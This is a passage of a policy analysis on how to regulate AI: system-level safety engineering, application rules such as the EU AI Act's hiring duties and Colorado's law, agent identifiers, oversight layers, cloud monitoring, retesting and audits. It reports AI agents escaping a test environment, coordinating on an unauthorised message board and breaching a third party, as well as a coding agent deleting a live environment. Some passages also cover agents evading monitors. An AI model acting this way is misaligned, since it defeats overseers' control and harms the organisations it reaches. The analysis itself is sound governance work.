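Dobbe goes further, arguing that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. His brief responds to the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in early 2025, which defined safety largely as the avoidance of harmful outputs and concentrated on technical measures to achieve it. He argues that safety can only be designed into a system as a whole, starting from what the setting of use requires and working down to requirements for each part. A developer that trains a model first and adds filters afterwards works in the opposite order. The filters may make the model's outputs more reliable, but they cannot support a claim that the model is safe.

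Dobbe also applies to AI what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Because software has few physical limits, its makers keep adding functions until nobody fully understands what it should and should not do. Companies under competitive pressure then patch each problem with more software instead of changing the design. Dobbe sees large generative models as the extreme case, since even their developers cannot explain how they work internally. For many safety-critical settings, he recommends simpler models that engineers can analyse, or something other than AI.

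This advice is persuasive for a hospital or a railway that can choose what it installs. It is less helpful to a legislator, because general-purpose models already exist and millions of people use them directly, with no system designer to state requirements for each use. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that safety is a property of a model, but they saw more value than Dobbe does in testing models as an early warning. Model tests can still be useful under Dobbe's argument, because if requirements flow down from the system to its parts, somebody has to check whether each part meets them.

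### Three replies from the model's side

Defenders of model-level rules can object that a safety case needs a defined operating environment, which a general-purpose model does not have. A developer could never finish a safety case for every possible use, and if the law waited for each use to appear, the model would be on the market before anyone had examined it. McDermid and colleagues partly accept this. They expect sector regulators to oversee AI built for specific purposes, and national AI regulators to concentrate on direct uses of general-purpose models, such as influencing an election. They note that a maritime authority has neither the legal power nor the capacity to consider risks outside shipping. They call upstream safety a tributary of downstream safety that also "remains a river in its own right".

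Another reply is that a hazard analysis depends on what the analysts can imagine. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any of the problems they found occur in practice, and they did not try to rank them. They used language models to propose some of the scenarios, which may have skewed what they considered. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, which would not be true of an agent deliberately evading its monitors. Someone analysing OpenAI's test environment before July 2026 might well have listed an escape from isolation without thinking of hundreds of agents cooperating on a message board. Open-ended testing of models has an advantage here because it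 can reveal behaviour that nobody had listed.

Mylius answers part of this objection. Developers' frameworks already depend on imagination, since they describe workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic way of finding hazards. STPA checks every control action against the same four questions, which at least makes omissions easier to spot. When he applied it to an existing outline of a safety case for an AI research agent, he found causes that the outline had not made explicit, including organisational ones. But the outline was not meant to be exhaustive, and he does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. In a pilot study of STPA on conventional software services at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery, Google judged in hindsight, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". McDermid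 and colleagues see merit in having a developer write a safety case and a separate team write an opposing "risk case", so that a regulator sees both.

The case for examining models is strongest for dangers that depend little on the setting. Aircraft engineers give special treatment to "particular risks", failures whose effects spread far beyond the part that failed. An engine that bursts out of its casing can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines as well as reduce thrust. McDermid and colleagues think that the theft of a model's weights and the dangerous capabilities for which developers set thresholds resemble such failures. A thief gets whatever knowledge of pathogens the weights contain, however carefully the developer designed its own product.

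For these dangers, a developer may be able to argue that context does not matter because the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. McDermid and colleagues question how strong this "inability" argument can be when nobody can fully inspect how the model works, even if skilled testers have tried to make it misbehave. The argument would also have to cover better scaffolds, longer running times and later fine-tuning, and it would no longer hold once models became capable enough to do the harm. The developer would then have to rely on its controls, and an assessor would need to know who operates them and whether they could fail together.

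## Regulating applications instead of models

Some laws regulate particular uses of AI, which an assessor has to examine to find out who operates a safeguard. Under this approach, called application-based regulation, legislators list the uses that could seriously affect people. A company takes on duties when it supplies or uses a system for one of them, whatever model the system runs on. The EU's rules on high-risk systems are the fullest example. China, the United Kingdom and Colorado also regulate applications but have designed their rules differently.

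### A hiring program under the AI Act

Suppose a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it to decide whom to interview. The firm advertises the program for recruitment, a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, so its intended purpose makes it high-risk. The firm can't use the exception for systems without significant risk, because the program profiles people and the exception never covers systems that do so.

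As provider, the firm does most of its work before the first sale. Article 9 requires it to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep doing so throughout the program's life. Article 10 requires training and test data that suit the people and places the program is intended for. Article 14 requires a design that lets a recruiter understand the ranking, notice when she is trusting it too much, and override it. Article 15 requires the instructions to state how accurate the program is. The firm then checks that it has met these requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the program in an EU database. For hiring software, no outside body has to confirm the firm's assessment.

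The supermarket chain is the deployer. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions, give trained staff the authority to overrule the program, and supply suitable data. The chain must keep the program's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the program helps to decide. A rejected applicant can ask what part the program played.

After the sale, the firm must monitor how the program performs for its customers, correct faults and report serious incidents. If the chain has reason to think the program endangers applicants' fundamental rights, it must stop using the program and tell the firm and the authorities. Regulators can order the firm to withdraw the program.

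A capability test of the underlying model would miss most of what these duties cover. The model might read CVs well in general and still misjudge the chain's own applicants, many of whom might write in a second language. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) gives a medical example, in which a model trained mostly on English-language literature from North American hospitals analyses records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. A model test also cannot show whether recruiters overrule the program when they should, or whether the chain has set the cut-off so high that nobody reads most applications. The Act addresses these problems by putting duties on the employer as well as the software firm.

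The checks are limited even as written. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system, but it mainly covers public services, credit scoring and some insurance. A private supermarket chain that uses AI to screen job applicants does not have to make this assessment.

The hiring duties have not begun either. The Digital Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2028. Until the hiring duties begin, the chain can use the program without any of the checks described above, though data protection and equality law still apply.

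### Audits designed for one job

The ranking program does only one thing, so it is comparatively easy to audit. An auditor can run it on past applications with known outcomes and count how many people it selects from each group. If it shortlists 120 of 400 men and 72 of 400 women, the selection rates are 30 and 18 percent, a ratio of 0.6. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

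If the recruiters paste applications into a general chatbot instead of using the program, one might ask who has the most experience and another who would fit in with the team. Each question could produce a different ratio, and so could an update to the model. Wang and colleagues explain that prompting and fine-tuning can make the same model behave quite differently on seemingly the same task. An auditor could test one wording, but the result might not hold for another.

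Agents make this harder because their abilities are uneven. Gardhouse and colleagues describe agents that match or exceed people on some tasks and fail dramatically on others. So an agent that sorts applications well may still mishandle the interviews it schedules, and an audit of the sorting would not reveal this.

Legislators have sometimes written rules for single-purpose software into laws that also cover chatbots. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill, HB 60, that defines AI to include systems that generate content and requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A credit-scoring program has such factors, perhaps income and missed payments, but a language model trained on billions of examples has no comparable list.

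Part of the audit still works when the tool changes, however. The chain knows whom it interviewed, so it can calculate the ratio from its own decisions, whether a ranking program, a chatbot or a recruiter made the shortlist. This is a practical reason to put duties on deployers, although the chain would detect a problem only after some applicants had lost their chance.

### Colorado, China and the United Kingdom

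Colorado passed the first comprehensive US state AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the old law would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems every year. The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops these requirements and focuses on what companies tell people about individual decisions.

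It covers "consequential decisions" in seven areas: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. The duties apply when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in such a decision and affects the result, for example by ranking or scoring someone. The developer must tell the deployer about the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. The deployer must give notice before using the system and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can correct wrong data and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and not simply accept the system's output.

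Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that having a recruiter read every ranking does not exempt an employer from the state's law. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), an October draft of the implementing rules went further. If a manager saw a tool's score and her decision matched it, the draft presumed that the score had influenced her, though the employer could try to prove otherwise. California's new rules on automated decisions are narrower, since they focus on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). The supermarket's ranking program could therefore fall under Colorado's law but outside California's rules if a recruiter made a real decision each time. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) adds that many systems may escape California's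 rules because the rules bind only businesses that the state's privacy act covers.

Colorado's law also covers less than its list of areas suggests. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) notes that the Act generally exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, including most hospitals. The state Department of Law believes the Act does not apply to state and local governments either, although government services are on the list.

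The department adopted final rules in November 2026, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027, but enforcement will probably start later because Elon Musk's xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, and that the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. According to Legal 500, the court's order also protects companies from enforcement over violations during that period. Individuals cannot sue under the Act, a limit that EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticizes.

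China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate companies that offer AI services to the public. They exempt research and internal use that the public cannot access. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures also require providers to uphold "core socialist values", so they serve political control as well as safety.

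Since 15 July 2026, further Chinese rules have covered services that imitate a human personality. A draft published in December 2025 would have required providers to warn users against excessive use and to intervene when someone showed signs of addiction. The *South China Morning Post* reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents ahead of the rules. Dependence develops over months of conversation, so a test before release would be unlikely to reveal it. But these rules on services apply only to those open to the public, so they would not cover an employer's internal ranking program.

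The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. A 2023 white paper set out five principles, including fairness and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. If the supermarket's program discriminated against women, the Equality Act would apply, and the Information Commissioner's Office could investigate how the chain used personal data. This approach doesn't rely on a list of AI uses, so it can cover an application nobody foresaw. But it depends on each regulator having the staff and powers to investigate, and it creates no general duty to check an AI system before selling it. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. In the same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

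### Where application rules fall short

General-purpose agents are a problem for every regulatory design that depends on purpose. In Europe, a provider that carefully excludes high-risk uses can leave its customer with the duties. Colorado reaches a similar result. Its definition leaves out general chat tools if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and their terms prohibit such use. A recruiter who ranks applicants with one anyway intends that use, so her employer probably becomes a deployer. But the chatbot's maker owes the employer no documentation, because it never marketed or configured the product for hiring. The employer would then have to explain to a rejected applicant a system it knows very little about.

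Colorado also excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. This exclusion makes sense for a program that sorts applications alphabetically, but a summary that omits an applicant's best job could keep her from getting an interview, just as a low score could. A regulator would have to decide when a summary becomes an inference that materially influences the decision.

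Lists also miss some uses. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only after they have attracted attention, and only within the areas it already covers. An office agent that deletes a shared drive and a chatbot that someone in debt consults at home both fall outside the EU's high-risk class unless a provider or deployer gives them a listed purpose.

Some people will ignore the rules, however the rules are written. An employer may hide its use of a ranking tool, and applicants who never learn of it cannot ask for a review. Requiring notices works better against careless employers than dishonest ones. A fraudster or an extremist will not register as a deployer. The UK's general laws have the same weakness, because they usually take effect after someone complains.

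### Could rules on use do the whole job?

Those who favour regulating use argue from the fact that one model can do many different things. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, children's stories raise questions about suitable content, legal documents about client confidentiality, and computer code about security flaws. A model-level rule covering all three can refer only to what they share, usually technical properties such as the model's size and training compute.

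Technical definitions also encourage evasion. Wang and colleagues describe European rules on genetically modified crops that targeted recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which can produce commercially useful traits with comparable or possibly greater risks. An AI developer could similarly redesign its training to stay below a threshold.

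Frazier and Reddie compare AI regulation to traffic law. Small Fiats driven at 90 miles an hour by inexperienced teenagers are more dangerous than heavy pickup trucks moving slowly through a town, and both kinds of driver must obey the same speed limit. They would therefore regulate the context of use and look at whether a model's training data suits it. But they confuse two parts of the EU AI Act when they describe the EU as labelling general-purpose AI "high-risk" because of its computing power. The Act uses computing power to help identify systemic-risk models, while its high-risk class already depends on use, much as they recommend. Their own proposal also relies partly on properties of the model. Training data is one, though it is a better guide than compute to where the model will work well, and they would keep compute thresholds as a trigger for closer scrutiny.

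The comparison with traffic is weakest for people who mean to do harm. Speed limits work because the police can identify drivers, most of whom want to keep their licences. Someone who plans to release a pathogen is already prepared to commit murder, so a rule against using AI for it adds little deterrence, and punishment afterwards cannot undo an epidemic.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts use-based rules but argues that they easily become onerous and that even good ones are insufficient. Software can be copied without limit, so one harmful use may spread faster than society can respond. He also expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year, making it available to many more people. Only a frontier developer, and not the supermarket chain, can lead some safeguards, such as checking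 training data for planted vulnerabilities, making a model resist hidden instructions and giving the government early access for tests.

Wang and colleagues prefer rules on use but accept an exception when three conditions hold. Rules that ignore the technology must be impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of a technical rule must outweigh its harms. Hiring does not meet the first condition, because employment law can address a biased shortlist whatever software produced it. Engineered pandemics are a much stronger case for an exception. Wang and colleagues compare catastrophic AI risks with nuclear safety, where governments control materials and facilities in advance because the damage would be irreversible. They also consider requiring image generators to block sexual images of real people made without consent, since the harm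 is immediate and easy to repeat.

Even where the exception applies, governments can act at points other than the model. Wang and colleagues trace a "risk chain" from a harmful intention, through a pathogen's genetic data, to a living agent and its release. At several points the attacker needs materials, equipment or skill, so governments can license laboratories and monitor suppliers. Wang and colleagues ask whether AI lets someone skip a step, substitute uncontrolled materials or work much faster. If AI mainly spreads knowledge, the physical barriers probably remain, and laws that depended on secrecy need attention first.

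### Whether model rules displaced application rules

The dates do not fit neatly with the claim that frontier laws caused rules on use to shrink.

| Date | Rules on uses | Rules on models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | |
| 2024 | Colorado enacts its first AI law, and the AI Act enters into force | The AI Act enters into force with model rules added, and California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
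| August 2025 | | EU model duties begin |
| September 2025 | | California enacts SB 53 |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its law with a narrower one | |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones its high-risk duties | Illinois enacts its frontier law |
| January 2027 | Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decisions begin | New York's and Illinois's frontier laws begin |
| December 2027 | EU duties on hiring and other listed uses begin | |
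| August 2028 | EU duties on AI in regulated products begin | |

In Europe, legislators added the model rules to the application rules. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed eight high-risk areas, as does the final Act. But the hiring duties will take effect 28 months after the model duties did. The official reason for the postponement, delays in preparing standards and national authorities, would have applied even without model rules. Application rules need working authorities in 27 countries and technical standards for many kinds of product, whereas the model rules needed one office and a voluntary code for a small group of companies. Model rules may therefore be quicker to put into operation. Work on them could also have drawn officials away from the high-risk standards, but the published reasons do not mention this.

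Colorado weakened its application rules while other states were passing frontier laws, but the pressure to do so did not come from those laws. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that lawmakers had been working to revise the first statute since the governor signed it. The federal Justice Department joined the litigation against that statute in April 2026, a month before the replacement became law. California adopted both application rules and frontier laws.

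*Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (National Law Review, 2026) identifies two dominant kinds of prominent state AI law, those covering frontier models and those covering specific uses of generative AI, such as companion chatbots and deepfakes. State legislators have therefore kept regulating uses, but mostly one product at a time. Colorado's broader law is an exception, but it no longer requires companies to look for discrimination before their systems start making decisions about people.

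## Duties that reach systems, agents and operation

Frontier laws impose no duties on the ten-person firm that builds a hacking agent on another company's model, and neither they nor the application rules require the start-up to examine its office agent. Goemans and colleagues would keep model-level governance and add duties covering systems that make a model much more capable, agents and their interactions, cloud services, and developers after release. They also favour supervising whole companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed for frontier developers. The paper by Goemans and colleagues sets out directions for research and leaves most of the legal detail open. The table shows one way to turn these ideas into duties.

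| Addition | Who would bear the duty | Possible trigger | Evidence it would produce | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System governance | A firm whose product makes a model much more capable | A large measured gain, or a product built for a field such as hacking | Tests of the finished product | Scaffolds that the model's developer never tried |
| Agent identifiers | The company running the agent, and the services it deals with | The agent acts outside that company | A record linking each action to an agent and a responsible person | Harm that nobody can trace |
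| Access limits and oversight | The company deploying the agent | Power over money, live systems or other people's data | Logs of approvals and refusals | Permissions that nobody has assessed |
| Cloud monitoring | Companies that rent out computing or host models | Suspicious content combined with unusual use of computing | Alerts and, in a few cases, logs | Misuse of models that their developers cannot see |
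| Monitoring after release | The model's developer | A new technique that raises a model's scores | Repeated test results | Pre-release tests that have gone out of date |

### Firms whose products add capability

Goemans and colleagues doubt that frontier safety duties beyond existing law would be feasible or useful for most companies that build on models. They make an exception for products much more capable than the base model, especially in coding, machine-learning research and cybersecurity. Providers of those products would run evaluations and add safeguards, as model developers do now. The base model's developer would help by explaining what its own tests measured and the limits of those tests.

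Finding these providers among a very large number of firms is the hard part, and Goemans and colleagues offer no threshold. A trigger based on measured gain would again give firms a reason not to test. A trigger based on purpose would avoid this, because a firm selling an agent that finds software flaws knows the agent's purpose without testing it. It would cover the ten-person firm, but it would also cover many companies doing the same work for defence, and it might miss a general coding agent that happens to be good at hacking.

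Neither trigger would cover the start-up's office agent, which may add nothing to the model's abilities. The agent's danger comes from the mailboxes and shared drives that customers open to it, so it needs a rule about permissions. System governance in this form still measures danger by capability, and so extends the logic of the model laws to a new set of firms.

### Identifying and restraining agents

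In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) deal with the systems around agents instead of the agents' own behaviour. They compare these systems to traffic lights, which shape what happens when drivers meet, and changes to the agents themselves to driver training, which improves the driver.

One of their proposals is identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a number plate and a registry tie a car to a driver. The name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when the law requires, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. A separate agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent and carry information about it. It could also link an agent to the helpers it creates. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had earlier described identifiers that connect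 an action to an agent's user, developer and deployer.

If the start-up's office agent and a supplier's agent together caused a loss, an investigator could use such records to find out which organisations to ask. Identifiers might also have helped in July 2026, when Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion without knowing who was behind it, but only if the agents that had escaped their test environment had kept presenting them. A criminal would not register an agent unless banks, shops and websites refused to deal with unregistered ones, and those services often cannot tell an agent from ordinary software or a person.

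Adoption is the main obstacle, since an identifier is useless to a service that does not recognise it. Chan and colleagues suggest that the EU's duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI could give identifiers a legal basis. Technical standards have moved faster than the law. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation released version 1.0 of A2A, a protocol that agents use to hand tasks to one another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that existing protocols and products still leave a gap in legal attribution.

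Identifiers also reduce privacy. Less anonymity can deter whistleblowers, and attackers could learn from a leaked log which agents are worth targeting and which websites those agents visit.

Chan and colleagues' other main tool for restraining an agent is an oversight layer, which detects when an action needs attention and lets someone reject it. Unlike an identifier, it works even if no other company adopts it. An oversight layer on Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, could have held any deletion of a live environment until a second person agreed. Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, though it may be impossible to undo an order that a supplier has already shipped. The oversight layer's records would show who approved what, but they would be weaker evidence of real control if staff approved a whole day's commands at once, as the engineer did in the invented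 billing case.

A service could also give agents a separate interface, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If malicious instructions were spreading among office agents, the service could close that channel and keep serving people. Chan and colleagues expected agents to use such channels because agents had trouble with websites designed for people. They warned in January 2025 that this difficulty might not last, and agents have improved a good deal since.

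For agents that deal with each other, Goemans and colleagues want better multi-agent evaluations first. These would suit a developer running many copies of one model, but they suit the open internet less well because no company could test its agent against every agent it might meet. A rule limiting what an agent may agree to without a person's approval would not require predicting how the other agent will behave, although agents would lose some of the speed that makes them useful.

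### Monitoring in the cloud

A cloud company can sometimes see activity that a model's developer cannot, such as a customer running an open-weight model on rented machines. Goemans and colleagues describe how the company could check its customers' identities, scan some content for signs of misuse, or look for unusual computing patterns. They think these methods would work best together.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers and ten are preparing attacks. A content scanner catches all ten but also flags 0.1 percent of the others, about 1,000 customers, so only about one alert in a hundred is genuine. Eight of the attackers also suddenly use more computing power, as do 1 percent of innocent customers. If the two signals are independent among innocent customers, about 18 customers trigger both, eight of them attackers.

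The two signals are probably not independent, because security firms looking for flaws would set off both for the same legitimate reason. With 300 such firms among the customers, fewer than 3 in 100 alerts would be genuine. Goemans and colleagues would therefore exempt activity that fits a verified customer's legitimate purpose, which makes the identity checks essential. Critics say these checks conflict with other rules, including privacy law.

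Computing use may also be a weak signal. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, a single attempt at the highest token limit cost about $10 on average, which would hardly stand out on a cloud bill. Goemans and colleagues doubt that extreme use will stay rare enough to notice. Where customers rent hardware to run their own models, reading the content might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data from the owner of the machine. Even with those advances, they question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Cloud monitoring is the least developed of their proposals, and it would not cover models run on private machines.

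### Testing again after release

The EU's Code of Practice already requires monitoring after release, while the American statutes require a new report only for a substantially modified model. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers test a deployed model again when someone finds a new way to improve it. Developers would learn of such techniques by watching public leaderboards for agents, code-sharing sites, research papers and social media. They could also work with outside parties to follow how customers use the model, and exchange information about attackers.

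A legal duty to retest would need a clear trigger. A result like the one Nvidia's harness reportedly achieved on ARC-AGI-3 could count as one. A regulator might require a new test within a fixed time after any outsider publishes a result that exceeds the developer's own by a set margin. But criminals do not publish their scaffolds, and improvements can appear faster than a company can repeat long tests.

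Forecasting could fill part of the interval. Goemans and colleagues think it is most promising for gains from running a system for longer, where researchers have begun to find regular relationships, and hardest for restricted assets and the combined effects of wide use. They do not yet consider it reliable enough to base safety decisions on. The need for repeated tests would grow if developers released models that keep learning during use, because a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour without anyone deciding to retrain it.

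A new result is useful only if the developer can act on it, which is largely impossible once the weights are public.

### Who checks the developers, and what they examine

Illinois's law is the only one of the three state frontier laws with a binding audit requirement. The audits are yearly and begin in 2028. According to a fact sheet from the vendor Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. However, much of the standard that the auditor checks against comes from the developer's own framework.

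California's laws of September 2026 regulate AI auditors without requiring any company to hire one. Starting in January 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered people from offering or conducting covered AI audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-designated "independent verification organizations". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and that their reports must describe the audit's limitations.

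SB 813's definition of an audit changed before enactment. In a version that the California Assembly analysed, an audit could examine whether the AI system or model itself complied with state law, or assess it against an advanced safety standard. In the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an audit assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model" that state law makes necessary. For a frontier developer under SB 53, that would largely mean checking whether the company followed its own framework. But the text also directs the state to consider whether a verifier can assess the risks of a system or model "in operation", so verifiers may still learn to examine running systems.

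The scope of an audit would have mattered a great deal in July 2026. An auditor of the model might have measured how well one agent could hack, while an auditor of the organisation might have asked who receives alerts and who can stop a run. Only someone with access to the running tests, or to timely reports from them, was likely to see the unauthorised message board that OpenAI staff first noticed in late May. The breach came about seven weeks later, and a yearly audit could easily have missed the whole sequence. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents or intervene in what they do.

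Governor Newsom responded to this weakness with an executive order on 18 September. The order asked experts to consider placing verifiers inside frontier companies and expanding reportable incidents to include loss of control, as in the attack on Hugging Face, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Under the resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, the state would set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These checks would cover much more of a model's life than the Illinois audit does.

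The panel also wants the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Neither change would have helped much in July, because OpenAI did not refuse to stop its agents once it understood what they were doing, and a 48-hour deadline counted from 20 July would have expired a day after the company told the public. Time was lost between the first warning and anyone recognising its importance. Both proposals are still recommendations, and legislators cannot introduce bills until they return in December.

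Auditors' independence is also a problem, because the companies they assess usually hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor can still hope that the company will hire it again. The panel suggests the state consider assigning evaluations itself.

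Voluntary schemes can also attract less trustworthy companies. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. They also cite research finding that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others. SB 813 makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm. This gives companies a reason to commission audits, and those that most expect to be sued may have the strongest reason.

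Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, whose Carnegie report appeared eight days before the panel's recommendations, treat verification as something California still has to build. They want better incident reporting, a stronger capacity for evaluation and assessment, and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research. They also stress deciding early which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They argue that a law that produces evidence is a sensible start, because acting too soon may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed. But the evidence would come mostly from frontier developers and would reveal little about a customer's permissions. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and one now works at the state office that receives incident reports.

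### OpenAI's proposals

In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases for frontier training should cover containment and monitoring as well as alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Containment and monitoring depend on the computers, software and staff around the model, and their failure was central to the July breach. Safety cases can also work well for training because the developer knows where the model is running, who operates it and what it can reach. The usual objection, that a general-purpose model has no defined operating environment, is much weaker there.

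OpenAI has also asked California to amend SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models that get round a company's internal controls. The first request closely matches what happened to Hugging Face, but read literally, it might not cover an agent that breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down its machines without exposing any data.

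Monitoring would not have been enough in July either, because OpenAI's staff let the run continue after an alert. A useful duty would also specify who must respond to an alert and when a test must end. Unless the law settled these matters and required an independent assessor, the developer would still choose the claims in its safety case and the evidence for them, and decide when that evidence was good enough. If California adopted OpenAI's definition of a serious incident, that would be better evidence of borrowing than the similarities between the company frameworks and SB 53, because the wording would have come from the company whose agents caused the incident.

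### Cost, paperwork and the position of large companies

Goemans and colleagues concede that critics may call these additions premature, because a patchwork of duties could spread regulators thin and rules for organisations can turn into box-ticking. They reply that waiting until model-level governance has plainly failed would leave governments unprepared. This argument is a good reason to develop the methods now, but a weaker reason to make them all compulsory.

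Fixed costs also favour the largest companies. An audit costing $500,000 would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a developer with $500 million in sales, and half the revenue of a firm with $1 million. Illinois avoids this by limiting audits to large developers, so small firms with dangerous agents are not audited. Licensing would raise the barrier for small firms further. A company that trains models, rents out computing and sells agents could meet most of the proposed duties in-house, while a smaller rival would need cooperation from suppliers that are also its competitors.

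Rules on access and approval avoid some of these problems. They need no agreement among companies, and a firm can tell, without testing the model, that it has given an agent control of a bank account or a live server. The duty could grow with the power granted, so a firm whose agent only drafts emails would have almost none. But companies do not always know what access they have granted. Amazon said that the engineer in the Kiro outage had broader permissions than expected, so someone would still have to check the actual permissions.
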